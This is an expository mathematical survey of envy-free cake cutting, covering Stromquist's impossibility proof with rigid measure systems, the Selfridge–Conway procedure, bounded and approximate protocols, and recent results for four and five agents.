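The adversary uses valuations for which only one pair of cuts works. Stromquist calls them a rigid measure system ("measure" is the mathematical term for an additive valuation of this kind). It has two cut points x < y and two values s < 1/3 < t with s + 2t = 1, and the agents value the pieces as follows:

| Piece | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
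| Left, [0,x] | t | s | t |
| Middle, [x,y] | t | t | s |
| Right, [y,1] | s | t | t |

In addition, every agent's density stays strictly between √2/2 and √2, or about 0.707 and 1.414.

For example, let x = 1/3, y = 2/3, t = 0.36 and s = 0.28, and let each agent spread its value evenly within each third of the cake. The densities are then 1.08 where the table has t and 0.84 where it has s.

The density bounds limit how large t can be. A values the left piece at t and B values it at s. The upper density bound is twice the lower one, so t < 2s, and substituting s = 1 − 2t gives t < 0.4. A slightly tighter bound follows from the fact that each of the three pieces is worth s to some agent. This means s is more than √2/2 times the length of each piece. The lengths sum to 1, so 3s > √2/2 and t is below about 0.382.

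Cuts at x and y give two envy-free divisions. From left to right, the pieces can go to A, B and C or to C, A and B. Either way, each agent values their own piece at t and no other piece at more than t.

To see that no other cuts work, suppose the referee cuts at x′ and y′ instead.

If x′ ≤ x and y′ ≥ y, with at least one inequality strict, the middle piece grows, and A and B both value it at more than t. Neither values any other piece at more than t, so both will accept only the middle piece.

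If the middle piece shrinks instead, no agent will take it, because every agent values it at less than t and values at least one outer piece at t or more.

The remaining possibility is that both cuts move in the same direction, and this is where the density bounds matter. Suppose they move right, and possibly one of them stays put. Let $S_1$ be the sliver between x and x′, which the left piece gains from the middle, and $S_2$ the sliver between y and y′, which the middle gains from the right. A and C now prefer the left piece to the right one, so B must take the right piece. B accepts it only if

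$$t - v_B(S_2) \ge t - v_B(S_1) + v_B(S_2),$$

that is, if B values $S_1$ at least twice as much as $S_2$. No density exceeds twice another, so $S_1$ must then be longer than $S_2$. For the same reason, A values $S_2$ at less than twice $S_1$, which gives

$$t + v_A(S_1) > t - v_A(S_1) + v_A(S_2).$$

The left side is A's value for the left piece, and the right side is A's value for the middle piece. So A wants the left piece, and no agent remains to take the middle, because C also wants the left piece. C's margin is even wider than A's because C's middle piece started at s instead of t.

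In the example, suppose the first cut moves right by 0.02 and the second by 0.01. B then values the middle and right pieces equally, at 0.3492, and is just willing to take the right one. But A and C both prefer the left piece. A values it at 0.3816 and C at 0.3768, and both value each of the other pieces at less than 0.35.

If both cuts move left, the argument is a mirror image. Only A could take the left piece, and whenever A accepts it, B and C both want the right one.

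### One step against the adversary

Suppose the referee asks A for its 0.36-point. A has density 1.08 on the left third, so it marks 1/3, which is one of the two correct cuts. The adversary now has to move that cut without changing A's answer.

The adversary keeps A's valuation exactly as it was and raises t from 0.36 to 0.361, which lowers s to 0.278. In the new system, the first correct cut is where A's value reaches 0.361, and the second is where it reaches 0.722:

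$$\frac{0.361}{1.08} \approx 0.3343, \qquad \frac{2}{3} + \frac{0.002}{0.84} \approx 0.6690.$$

B and C must now value the pieces between these cuts according to the table, with the new s and t. The adversary alters their densities only within 0.05 of the old cuts, spreading the value evenly on either side of each new cut:

| Stretch of cake | B's new density | C's new density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2833 to 0.3343 | 0.785 | 1.080 |
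| 0.3343 to 0.3833 | 1.141 | 0.835 |
| 0.6167 to 0.6690 | 1.012 | 0.783 |
| 0.6690 to 0.7167 | 1.155 | 1.155 |

All eight densities are within the bounds, so the new valuations are a rigid measure system too. Each altered window holds the same total value as before, so B and C still give the same value to [0,u] for every point u outside the windows. If all the earlier marks are out there, no earlier answer changes. (If there were a mark at 0.34, the adversary would use narrower windows and a smaller change in t.)

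The referee has a mark at 1/3 and learns that [0,1/3] is worth 0.36 to A and C and about 0.277 to B. Even if the referee guesses 2/3 for the other cut, B and C both want the right piece. B values the right piece at 0.3634 and the middle at 0.3593, while C values the right piece at 0.3629 and the left at 0.36. Whichever of them doesn't get the right piece will envy the agent who does, though the envy can be as small as about 0.003.

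Stromquist proves that the adversary can always do this. Every condition on the new densities is a strict inequality that held before the change, so it still holds if t moves by a small enough amount. If the referee had asked B or C for the mark, the adversary would have kept that agent's valuation and altered the other two. Both correct cuts always move, so it doesn't matter which one the referee had found.

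### Keeping it up forever

The adversary repeats this whenever a mark lands on a correct cut, and the current valuations always agree with every answer so far. If the referee stops at any stage, at least one cut is wrong for those valuations, so the resulting division leaves someone envious.

A protocol might also make queries forever. To show that it is not finite, the adversary must produce a single set of valuations for which it never stops, even though the adversary may have changed the valuations infinitely often. Stromquist solves this by making the windows shrink to zero and taking the limit of the valuations.

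The windows can be nested so that each new pair lies inside the previous one and contains none of the marks made so far. The correct cuts then converge to two points that lie inside every pair. Neither point can be a mark, because every mark is outside all later windows.

The valuations also converge. Every point of the cake except the two limiting cuts eventually stays outside the windows, so the adversary changes the densities there only finitely many times, and their final values are strictly within the bounds. The adversary also keeps t above 1/3 by some fixed margin, so t and s remain different in the limit. The limiting valuations therefore form a rigid measure system, and they are consistent with every answer the referee received.

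When the protocol runs on these valuations from the beginning, the referee asks the same questions, hears the same answers and never marks either of the only two points where the cuts could go.

Brânzei and Nisan bound how quickly the referee can approach the correct cuts. Their adversary starts with the cuts hidden in the windows from 0.34 to 0.35 and from 0.67 to 0.68. Each time a mark lands in a window, the adversary hides the cuts in new windows a hundredth as wide. While the windows have width k, every division along existing marks leaves some agent envious by at least k/100. Each new mark therefore improves the referee's accuracy by at most two decimal places. This rules out a bounded exact protocol, which would have to achieve every accuracy with the same number of questions. Ruling out an unbounded protocol requires taking the limit.

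### More than three agents

For more agents, Stromquist extends the table so that each agent values two neighbouring pieces at t and the rest at s, with the last agent's pair made up of the two end pieces. With five agents it looks like this, where s < 1/5 < t and 2t + 3s = 1:

| Agent | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Piece 4 | Piece 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | t | s | s | s |
| 2 | s | t | t | s | s |
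| 3 | s | s | t | t | s |
| 4 | s | s | s | t | t |
| 5 | t | s | s | s | t |

There are again two envy-free assignments. From left to right, the pieces can go to agents 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 or to agents 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Stromquist writes that the rest of the proof is exactly the same as for three agents.

With more than three agents, however, the density bounds must be tighter. With three agents, shifting both cuts left fails because each of the two slivers would have to be longer than the other. With four agents, the middle of the three slivers must be longer than each of its neighbours but shorter than the two together, which is possible. Densities that differ by nearly a factor of two can then allow a second set of envy-free cuts close to the first. The adversary can remove these extra solutions by choosing t close enough to 1/n, which keeps the densities closer together.

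Brânzei and Nisan use another construction when the number of agents is a multiple of three. With six agents, A, B and C value only the left half of the cake, D, E and F value only the right half, and each trio forms a rigid measure system on its own half. Every agent needs a piece that includes some of the half it values, so the first trio gets the three leftmost pieces. If the cut between the trios is at or to the right of the middle, A, B and C must divide the whole left half among themselves, which requires its one correct pair of cuts. Otherwise, D, E and F must do the same with the whole right half. The adversary prevents the referee from finding the correct pair in either half. However, these agents are not hungry, because each places no value on half of the cake.

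### Well-behaved agents do not help

The three agents in the example are additive and hungry, and their densities differ from 1 by at most 0.16. Taking t = 0.334 and s = 0.332 brings the densities on the same thirds even closer to 1, at 1.002 and 0.996, and the adversary can keep every later density within one percent of 1. So the impossibility theorem holds even if every agent values all parts of the cake almost equally. The existence theorem needs much weaker assumptions, and strengthening them in this way does not make a finite protocol possible.

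Telling the referee that the agents form a rigid measure system doesn't help either. The referee would then know that the cuts are at A's t-point and 2t-point, and would only have to find t. The referee can even tell from the agents' choices whether a guess for t is too high or too low. If the referee cuts at the points for a guess that is too low, B and C both want the right piece, as they did at 1/3 and 2/3 after the adversary's change. If the guess is too high, neither wants it.

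The referee can therefore keep halving the range that contains t. Since t is between 1/3 and about 0.382, ten rounds locate it to within 0.00005. Brânzei and Nisan use this search for A's t to find a nearly envy-free division quickly in rigid systems with any fixed number of agents. Their version allows each agent a different s and t. An approximate division is therefore easy to find even for the valuations that prevent any finite protocol from finding an exact one.

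Two agents with the same halfway point also have only one envy-free cut, but the referee can find it by asking either agent for the 1/2-point. With three agents, the referee doesn't know in advance which value to ask for, because it depends on the agents' private valuations.

A restriction on valuations can defeat the adversary if it prevents local changes. The adversary has to alter B's and C's valuations only near two points, which is impossible if, for example, their densities must be polynomials of a known degree. Brânzei and Nisan mention polynomial valuations as an exception to the impossibility. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) gives an exact protocol for agents who accept several pieces instead of one interval each.

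### Could the referee try every rational number?

An unbounded protocol has no fixed limit on the number of questions, so a natural idea is to go through a list of all the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each number α in the list, the referee asks every agent for its α-point, stopping as soon as some envy-free division cuts only at marks already made.

This protocol solves the running example, because 0.36 and 0.72 are rational and A's marks for them are the two correct cuts. It also succeeds for hungry additive agents whenever the envy-free pairs of cuts fill a region with some width, as in the easy case for three agents. The marks eventually come arbitrarily close to every point of the cake, so some pair of them must lie in that region.

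The referee's procedure fails for rigid systems in which t is irrational. For example, if t = √2/4 (about 0.3536) and the cuts stay at 1/3 and 2/3, the three agents value the cake left of the first cut at t, 1 − 2t and t, and the cake left of the second at 2t, 1 − t and 1 − t. All six values are irrational, so neither cut is any agent's α-point for a rational α, and the referee never finishes.

The referee could also find these particular cuts by marking the cake directly at every rational point, but the adversary can make x and y irrational as well. Adding all the algebraic numbers (the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients) to the list doesn't help, since t can be a number such as π/9, about 0.349, that isn't algebraic. Any list leaves out some possible values of t, because these values fill an interval and no list contains every number in an interval.

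That last argument applies only to referees who fix their list of numbers in advance. A referee who uses the answers to choose questions can ask about numbers outside any such list, because an agent's 1/2-point can be any real number and the referee can use it in the next calculation. Stromquist calls these complications "logical thickets" and does not pursue them. The adversary argument still covers such referees, because it places no limit on how they choose their next question.

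For each protocol, Stromquist constructs valuations on which it fails. No single rigid system defeats every protocol, because for any given system, some protocol has the correct t built into its first question and finds the division at once. Chèze (2019), in *Cake Cutting: Explicit Examples for Impossibility Results*, points out that one could therefore imagine that the bad valuations are complicated and never arise in practice.

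Explicit bad examples become possible if we restrict the referee's arithmetic, which the usual query model leaves unlimited. Chèze allows the referee only to add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare, starting from rational numbers and the agents' answers. The example concerns equitable division, in which the agents must value their own pieces equally, and it needs only two agents. One values [0,x] at x and the other at $x^5$. An equitable cut c must satisfy $c^5 + c = 1$, which reduces to

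$$c^3 + c^2 = 1,$$

so c is about 0.755. The answers to this referee's questions can introduce only fifth roots, and field theory shows that no finite combination of those produces the solution of this cubic equation. These two valuations therefore defeat every protocol of this restricted kind. Chèze does not give a corresponding example for envy-free division.

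## Which requirement causes the impossibility

Stromquist's theorem rules out finite protocols that meet four requirements at once: each agent gets a single interval, nobody envies anyone, no cake is left over, and the result is exact. If we drop or weaken any one of them, a protocol can meet the rest within a number of queries known in advance.

### Several intervals each

Around 1960, John Selfridge and John Conway independently found an exact protocol for three agents who accept more than one interval each. It works for A, B and B's twin, the agents whose two cuts needed endless adjustment. A values the cake uniformly, while B and the twin value it with density 3/2 on the left half and 1/2 on the right.

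1. A cuts the cake into three pieces of equal value to A, at 1/3 and 2/3. B and the twin both value these pieces at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.
2. B trims its favourite piece until it is worth the same as B's second favourite. This shortens the left piece to [0,2/9], which B values at 1/3, like the middle piece. The referee sets the trimmings, [2/9,1/3], aside.
3. The twin chooses one of the three main pieces, then B, then A. B must take the trimmed piece if the twin has left it. Suppose the twin takes the trimmed piece, B the middle and A the right.
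4. Whichever of B and the twin lacks the trimmed piece cuts the trimmings into three parts of equal value to itself. Here that is B, and each part has length 1/27.
5. The holder of the trimmed piece chooses a part first, then A, then the agent who cut them.

Nobody is envious after step 3, because the twin chose first, B had two favourite pieces and could lose only one, and A has an untrimmed piece. Sharing out the trimmings in step 5 creates no envy either. A values its own piece at 1/3, the twin's at 2/9 and the trimmings at 1/9, so A would not envy the twin even if the twin got all the trimmings. A does not envy B because A chooses before B, and B envies nobody because B values the three parts of the trimmings equally.

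If the twin, A and B take the parts in order from left to right, the twin gets [0,7/27] and B gets [8/27,2/3]. A gets the right third of the cake and the sliver from 7/27 to 8/27. Only A's share is in two pieces, but that is enough to let the procedure finish, because a sliver no longer has to join the piece next to it. In *Waste Makes Haste*, Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) count at most 13 queries for the whole procedure.

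### From three agents to any number

A's advantage over the twin is the basis of the general protocols. Suppose that the agents have bundles $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and that some cake R is still unallocated. One agent dominates another if its advantage is at least as large as its value for everything still unallocated. For agents i and j, this means

$$v_i(R) \le v_i(X_i) - v_i(X_j).$$

Agent i would then not envy j even if j received all of R. Once every agent outside some group dominates every agent inside it, the outsiders can leave with what they have, and the group divides R by the same method with fewer agents.

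To create dominations, one agent cuts the remaining cake into n pieces it values equally, and the referee trims some of them so that each agent gets part of a different piece without envy. The cutter then has an advantage over an agent with a trimmed piece, and further rounds shrink the remaining cake until the cutter dominates that agent. But if the cutter already dominates that agent, this creates no new domination. Other agents' advantages may be so small that no fixed number of rounds would shrink the remaining cake enough.

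Brams and Taylor's 1995 protocol is finite but not bounded. Aziz and Mackenzie (2016), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol*, gave the first bounded protocol for every n. It stores an enormous number of partial divisions, finds many that follow the same pattern, and swaps pieces within them to create new dominations. The bound on its queries is a tower of six n's:

$$n^{n^{n^{n^{n^n}}}}.$$

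For five agents, the top three fives alone, $5^{5^5}$, make a number with 2,185 digits. Sokolov reduced the bound to about $n^{8n^2}$ in 2023, which is $10^{800}$ for ten agents, ignoring lower-order terms.

In September 2026, Ye and Bai's *Cutting Down the Tower* reduced the bound to $2^n$ times a fixed power of n. When an agent's advantage over a piece is tiny, their protocol adds a little cake to that piece so the agent would accept it in a swap. When the advantage is large, a modest number of rounds turns it into a domination. Different swaps may need the same partial division, and Aziz and Mackenzie avoided these conflicts by storing a very large number of partial divisions. Ye and Bai instead rule out in advance any swap that only a few of the partial divisions allow, so they need only polynomially many.

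The trimming still took exponentially many queries. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026), from October, gives a randomised protocol that avoids this, using about $n^{30}$ queries on average. In November, Aziz gave a deterministic protocol that needs on the order of $n^6 \log n$ queries.

Earlier protocols found a suitable trim by searching through the possible orders of agents and pieces. Aziz's referee considers every assignment of pieces to agents at once, and rounds the questions so that all the assignments can share the same answers. After each batch of questions, a test on the median results either finds the right trim or eliminates at least half of the remaining assignments. Ten agents have 3,628,800 possible assignments, so 22 batches are enough. The referee's arithmetic still grows roughly as fast as n!, but the query model does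 not count it.

Procaccia proved in 2009 that any envy-free protocol needs at least on the order of $n^2$ queries, so a gap remains. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, argues that the field needs a protocol people can understand more than it needs a faster one. An earlier version of Aziz and Mackenzie's proof contained an error, which a five-agent counterexample exposed in 2017 and a revision fixed. Psomas's own protocol uses $2^{O(n \log n)}$ queries, more than Ye and Bai's, but its description and proof take only a few pages. (Language models drafted the proofs, and Psomas chose the simplest and checked them line by line.)

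These protocols are of little use to someone who needs a single long slot on a machine. Aziz and Mackenzie's separate protocol for four agents can make 203 cuts, which gives each agent an average of 51 pieces.

### One interval each, with some cake left over

A protocol that may discard cake could avoid envy by discarding all of it, so a useful protocol must also guarantee each agent some share of the cake's value.

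For three agents, we can stop the Selfridge–Conway procedure after step 3 and discard the trimmings. In the example, each agent then has one interval worth 1/3 to it, and a ninth of the cake's length is discarded. To guarantee each agent a minimum share in general, B must halve its favourite piece instead of trimming it if it values that piece at more than twice its second favourite. The agents then choose from all four pieces. Each gets a favourite among them, and they make up the whole cake, so its share is worth at least 1/4.

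If A always cuts first, no better guarantee is possible, because the others may both value A's pieces at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But Segal-Halevi and colleagues show that a referee who can choose who cuts and who trims can guarantee 1/3. The referee works through nine plans on paper, at least one of which must succeed, and then carries out one that does. This takes at most 54 queries.

For more agents, the early cutters make spare pieces. With four agents, the first cuts the cake into five equal pieces. The second cuts as few pieces as necessary to have three equal favourites, and the third does the same to have two equal favourites. Later agents may cut some of an earlier agent's favourites, but each of the first three still has at least two after all the cuts. The agents then choose in reverse order, and Hall's theorem shows that everyone can get a favourite. There are eight pieces in all, so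 each agent gets at least 1/8 of the cake's value. A more careful protocol for four agents raises this to 1/7.

For n agents, this method guarantees each a share of $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 1/512 for ten agents. Aziz and Mackenzie improved the guarantee to 1/(3n), or 1/30 for ten. Identical agents can't all get more than 1/n, so their guarantee is within a factor of three of the best possible.

In their protocol, an agent with no piece yet marks n intervals in the unallocated cake, each worth exactly 1/(3n) to that agent. The trimming routine then offers every agent part of a different interval, and agents who already have a piece keep whichever of the two they prefer.

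There is always room for these n intervals. The agent values each piece that others hold at less than 1/(3n), so together those pieces are worth less than 1/3. These pieces split the rest of the cake into at most n stretches, and each stretch has less than 1/(3n) left unused at its end, for a total of less than 1/3. At least 1/3 of the cake's value remains, which is enough for the n intervals. The drawback is a bound of $n^3(n^2)^n$ queries, which is $10^{23}$ for ten agents.

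### Proportionality instead of no envy

A contiguous division that gives every agent at least 1/n by its own valuation is much easier to find. Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published an efficient method in 1984. Each agent marks the point that splits the cake into two parts it values equally. If n is even, the referee cuts at the (n/2)-th mark from the left. The agents whose marks are at or to the left of the cut share the left part, and the others share the right part. (If several marks coincide at the cut, the referee breaks the tie so that the groups are equal in size.) Every agent values its group's part at half the cake or more, and each group repeats the procedure on its part. If n is odd, each agent instead marks the point that divides the cake's value in proportion to the sizes of the two groups.

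The four agents are A, B, the twin and C, whose tastes mirror B's. B and the twin mark 1/3, A marks 1/2 and C marks 2/3, so the referee cuts at 1/3. B and the twin then split the left part at 1/6, and each gets a piece it values at exactly 1/4. In the right part, A marks 2/3 and C marks 13/18, so the referee cuts at 2/3. A gets a piece it values at 1/3, and C gets one it values at 1/2.

The result is proportional, but B values A's piece, [1/3,2/3], at 1/3 and its own at only 1/4. After the first cut, B has no influence on how A and C divide the right part. A proportional protocol can let the two groups work separately because proportionality depends only on how each agent values its own piece, but an envy-free protocol can't.

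Each round of halving takes about n queries, and there are about $\log_2 n$ rounds. For 1,024 agents, that is ten rounds and about 10,000 queries. Woeginger and Sgall proved that every contiguous protocol needs at least order n log n queries, if cut and value queries both count.

Even and Paz also conjectured that no deterministic protocol could work with a number of cuts proportional to n. In June 2026, Arndt, Moseley and colleagues disproved this in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake* with a protocol that uses on the order of n cut queries and $n^2$ value queries.

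### A fixed amount of envy

The last requirement to relax is exact envy-freeness. *Contiguous Cake Cutting* (Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong, 2019) gives a simple method for any number of additive agents that keeps each agent's envy to at most 1/3. The referee moves a knife from left to right. As soon as the piece behind the knife is worth 1/3 to an agent who has no piece yet, that agent takes it, and the knife starts a new piece. When the knife reaches the right end, the remaining cake goes to an agent without a piece, or to the last agent who took one if everybody has a piece. The referee can replace the moving knife with cut queries by asking each agent without a piece where the next piece would reach a value of 1/3.

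An agent who took a piece during the process has at least 1/3, so any other piece is worth at most 2/3 to it. An agent who never took one values each piece that others took at no more than 1/3, because otherwise it would have claimed that piece earlier. It also values the remaining cake at less than 1/3. In both cases, the agent's envy is at most 1/3.

Two agents with uniform valuations show that the envy can be this large. One takes the first third of the cake, and the other takes the second third and then the final third. With ten agents the guarantee is weak, since a proportional share is only 1/10 and some agents may get nothing. Arunachaleswaran, Barman and colleagues (2019), in *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces*, address this with a method that ensures each agent values its own piece at least nearly half as much as any other piece.

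In *Approximation Algorithms for Envy-Free Cake Division with Connected Pieces*, Barman and Kulkarni (2022) keep that guarantee and reduce the largest possible envy to 1/4 + o(1), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. They look for intervals worth at least 1/4 to an agent, with at most 1/2 of the cake's value on each side. For an agent who values the cake uniformly, the interval from 3/8 to 5/8 qualifies. The other pieces are also connected, so each lies entirely on one side of this interval and is worth at most 1/2 to the agent. An agent who receives such an interval therefore has envy of at most 1/4, however the others divide the rest.

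The algorithm treats such an interval as worth the whole cake to that agent. It starts with empty pieces and repeatedly gives some agent a better stretch of unassigned cake, while keeping everyone's envy within the limit. This can leave n + 1 unassigned stretches between and around the n pieces. To reduce their number, the algorithm finds any cycle of agents who each envy the next and gives each of them the piece it envies. Some agent is then envied by nobody, and its piece can safely grow a little. Once at most n stretches remain, the algorithm adds each one to a neighbouring piece.

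Both algorithms run in polynomial time, counting the referee's calculations as well as the queries. Brânzei and Nisan's brute-force method can reduce the envy further, to any level ε, but Goldberg and colleagues point out that searching through the possible divisions takes exponential time. If agents accept several separate pieces, the calculation is easy too. The referee cuts the cake into pieces worth at most ε to every agent, and the agents take turns choosing their favourite remaining piece, so no agent envies another by more than ε.

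## Approximate division for three, four and five agents

Stromquist's theorem does not apply if a little envy is allowed. For additive agents, the brute-force search described earlier then always succeeds, but with three agents and an ε of 0.01 it takes about 2,400 queries. Making ε a thousand times smaller raises the number to 2.4 million, whereas a search that halves its range in every round needs only ten more rounds for the same reduction. An efficient protocol is attractive because its number of queries grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

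Su's existence theorem lets an agent's choice depend on all the cuts at once. For preferences that general, Deng, Qi and Saberi (2009) proved in *On the Complexity of Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that n agents may require on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{n-2}$ queries. An efficient protocol therefore needs assumptions that Su's theorem does not make. The efficient protocols for three, four and five agents assume that an interval's value depends only on the interval itself and that valuations are monotone.

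### A moving knife for three agents

In a moving-knife procedure, the referee slides one or more knives along the cake while the agents watch, and stops when some agent reports a tie. Stromquist published such a procedure for three agents in 1980, and Julius Barbanel and Steven Brams published another in 2004. Theirs works as follows for additive agents:

1. Each agent marks the point that has a third of the cake's value to its right. The agent with the rightmost mark, say A, cuts there and then halves the rest, so that all three pieces are worth 1/3 to A.
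2. The other two agents value the right piece at no more than 1/3, so each has a favourite among the left and middle pieces. If they can take different favourites, A takes the right piece and the procedure ends.
3. If both want the left piece, the referee slides a sword leftwards from the first cut. A keeps a second knife at the point that halves, by A's valuation, everything to the right of the sword. The referee stops when one of the other two likes another piece as much as the left one.

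If both want the middle piece instead, the sword starts at the second cut and moves left, while A's knife keeps the two outer pieces equal.

For A, B and B's twin, the marks are at 2/3, 4/9 and 4/9, so A cuts at 1/3 and 2/3. B and the twin both want the left piece. When the sword is at z, A's knife is at (1+z)/2, and B and the twin value the left piece at 3z/2 and the middle one at 3/4 − 5z/4. These values are equal when z = 3/11, which puts A's knife at 7/11. The twin can then take the left piece, B the middle and A the right. The endless adjustments in the first example approached these cuts but never reached them.

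As the sword moves left, the left piece shrinks and the cake to its right grows. By monotonicity, the two pieces that A keeps equal never lose value, so A never comes to prefer the left piece. The other two agents must stop preferring it at some point, because it is empty when the sword reaches 0.

The procedure is consistent with Stromquist's theorem, which rules out only finite protocols. B and the twin compare the pieces at every position of the sword, and there are infinitely many positions between 1/3 and 3/11. A referee limited to queries can test any finite number of positions and still miss the one where the tie occurs.

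### Halving instead of sliding

Brânzei and Nisan turned this procedure into an efficient protocol by replacing the slide with a search. In the example, both B and the twin want the left piece when the sword is at 1/3, and neither wants it when the sword is at 0. The referee asks A for the point halfway between these positions by A's valuation, which is 1/6, and for the matching position of the second knife. B and the twin do not want the left piece there, so the tie lies between 1/6 and 1/3. Two more rounds narrow the range to between 1/4 and 7/24. (If only one of them wanted the left piece at some tested position, that division would already be envy-free.)

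After about log(1/ε) rounds, the remaining range is worth less than ε to A. It may still be worth a lot to B, because Brânzei and Nisan put no limit on the agents' densities. The referee therefore fixes one cut and repeatedly halves the other cut's range by B's valuation. A will accept any cut in that range, since moving the cut within it changes the values of A's pieces by at most ε. The whole search takes on the order of log(1/ε) queries. No protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the adversary described earlier reveals at most two decimal places per query.

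Brânzei and Nisan also gave the first formal definition of a moving-knife procedure. They proved that a query protocol can imitate any such procedure with a fixed number of agents and knives, again using about log(1/ε) queries, if the densities stay between two positive constants.

### Counting doors without visiting them

In Su's proof, the walk through the small triangles that make up the triangle of cuts could be very long. For three agents whose valuations are monotone but not necessarily additive, Deng and colleagues found a way to skip most of this walk.

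Suppose the first cut is fixed and the second moves from left to right. The left piece stays the same, the middle piece grows and the right piece shrinks. By monotonicity, an agent's favourite can change only from the right piece to the left one and then to the middle, possibly skipping a step. Each agent therefore changes favourites at most twice, and the referee can find these changes by binary search.

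The owners of the grid points take turns along this line, so between changes the labels repeat in threes. The referee can therefore count the doors (edges with labels 1 and 2) by arithmetic, without asking about every point. If a region's boundary has an odd number of doors, then by the walking argument some small triangle inside has all three labels. When the referee cuts such a region along a line, one part again has an odd number of doors on its boundary, and the referee keeps that part.

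In the example with 360,000 small triangles, about ten cuts in each of two directions are enough. In general, the number of lines and the number of queries per line are both proportional to log(1/ε), so the total is on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ value queries.

### Four agents

Moving-knife procedures for four agents also existed, but they made more than the three cuts a contiguous division allows. One by Brams, Taylor and William Zwicker used eleven, and Barbanel and Brams reduced this to five. Brânzei and Nisan conjectured that contiguous division among four agents would require on the order of 1/ε queries, even with additive valuations. Since efficient protocols can simulate moving-knife procedures, a proof of this conjecture would also have shown that no such procedure exists with only three cuts.

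Hollender and Rubinstein disproved the conjecture. In their method, agent 1 first cuts the cake into four pieces it values equally. If the other three agents can each take a different favourite piece, agent 1 can take the remaining one and the division is envy-free. Otherwise, at least two of those three agents want the same piece.

The cuts now move continuously, shrinking the contested piece while keeping agent 1 indifferent among the other three, until the other agents' demand spreads to a second piece. At that point, either every agent can be given a favourite piece, or two pieces are each a favourite of at least two of the other agents. In the second case, agent 1 keeps only two favourites, which both grow, while one of the other agents stays indifferent between the two contested pieces. The cuts may switch between these two patterns of movement several times.

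Under both patterns, agent 1's favourite pieces become more valuable to it. Their value can't exceed agent 1's value for the whole cake, so the movement must end. Hollender and Rubinstein show that it can end only at an envy-free division.

The referee doesn't have to follow this path. For a given value α of agent 1's favourite pieces, there are 22 candidate divisions to check. In four of them, agent 1 values three pieces at α. In the other eighteen, agent 1 values two pieces at α and one of the other agents is indifferent between the remaining two. Once a small change makes every agent hungry, monotonicity makes the cuts in each candidate unique and lets the referee find them by binary search.

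The referee then searches over α, keeping a lower value at which some candidate fits one of the patterns and an upper value at which none does. The path that starts from the candidate at the lower value must end at an envy-free division before α reaches the upper value. Once the two values are close enough, that candidate is nearly envy-free, because the cuts can't move far along such a short stretch of path. The search takes on the order of $\log^3(1/\varepsilon)$ value queries for monotone agents, and on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries for additive agents with cut queries.

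### An agent who might leave

According to Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, all attempts to extend this approach to five agents failed. The two protocols that solved the case in November 2026 start differently. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues report that they obtained their algorithm through conversations with ChatGPT 6 Astra, and Mackenzie and Suzuki report that they used OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude to develop their proofs.

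Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues begin with one cut m, called the anchor. For each position of the anchor, they choose one piece fewer than there are agents. These pieces must be robust, meaning that whichever agent leaves, the others can share them without envying each other. The agents may still prefer the leftover piece. They then move the anchor until some agent likes the leftover piece exactly as much as its favourite of the chosen pieces. That agent takes the leftover piece, and the other agents share the chosen ones.

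With three agents, the chosen pieces are [0,ℓ] and [ℓ,m], and the leftover piece is [m,1]. Each agent marks the point that splits [0,m] into two parts it values equally, and ℓ is the median of the three marks. At least two agents then like [0,ℓ] at least as much as [ℓ,m], and at least two like [ℓ,m] at least as much as [0,ℓ]. An agent whose mark is at ℓ belongs to both groups. If any one agent leaves, each piece still has at least one remaining agent who likes it at least as much as the other piece, so the two agents can share the pieces without envy.

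This is how the method works for A, B and C, where B prefers the left side of the cake and C the right:

| Anchor m | A's mark | B's mark | C's mark | Cut ℓ | Agents who prefer [m,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.300 | A and C |
| 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.283 | 0.517 | 0.350 | C |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.567 | 0.400 | none |

As m rises from 0.7 to 0.8, C must become indifferent between the middle and right pieces. This happens at m = 8/11 and ℓ = 4/11, where C values both at 9/22. So C takes the right piece, B the left and A the middle. These cuts are one corner of the small region of envy-free cuts found earlier for these agents.

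Such an anchor exists for any three hungry agents with monotone valuations. At m = 0 the leftover piece is the whole cake and everyone prefers it, while at m = 1 it is empty and nobody does. Monotonicity and hunger give each agent exactly one halfway mark, which moves continuously with m, so the pieces also change continuously. By the intermediate value theorem, there is an anchor where nobody strictly prefers the leftover piece but somebody is indifferent. The referee approximates this anchor with an outer search, running an inner search for the marks at each trial anchor. This takes on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ value queries.

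### Two gaps for five agents

The obvious extension to four agents adds a piece [m,r] to the right of the anchor. It fails when m is close to 1, because [m,r] is then so small that nobody wants it and the three pieces can't be robust. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues solve this by allowing a gap on the left side of the anchor too, which also gives them room for a fourth piece and a fifth agent:

```
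0                          m                          1
|-- P1 --|  gap L  |-- P2 --|-- P3 --|  gap R  |-- P4 --|
```

Piece P1 grows right from 0, P2 grows left from m, P3 grows right from m, and P4 grows left from 1. Each piece can grow into a gap without moving any other piece. For every anchor, the four pieces must be robust for the five agents, and at least one gap must be closed.

To find such pieces, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use weights, much as Gale did. Agent i divides a total weight of 1 among the four pieces, giving piece $P_j$ the weight

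$$w_{ij} = \frac{2^{5v_i(P_j)/\delta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{4} 2^{5v_i(P_k)/\delta}},$$

where δ is a small positive number. Almost all of the weight goes to the agent's favourites. A piece that the agent values at least δ below its favourite gets a weight of at most 1/32. The aim is to choose the lengths so that each piece gets a total weight of 5/4 from the five agents.

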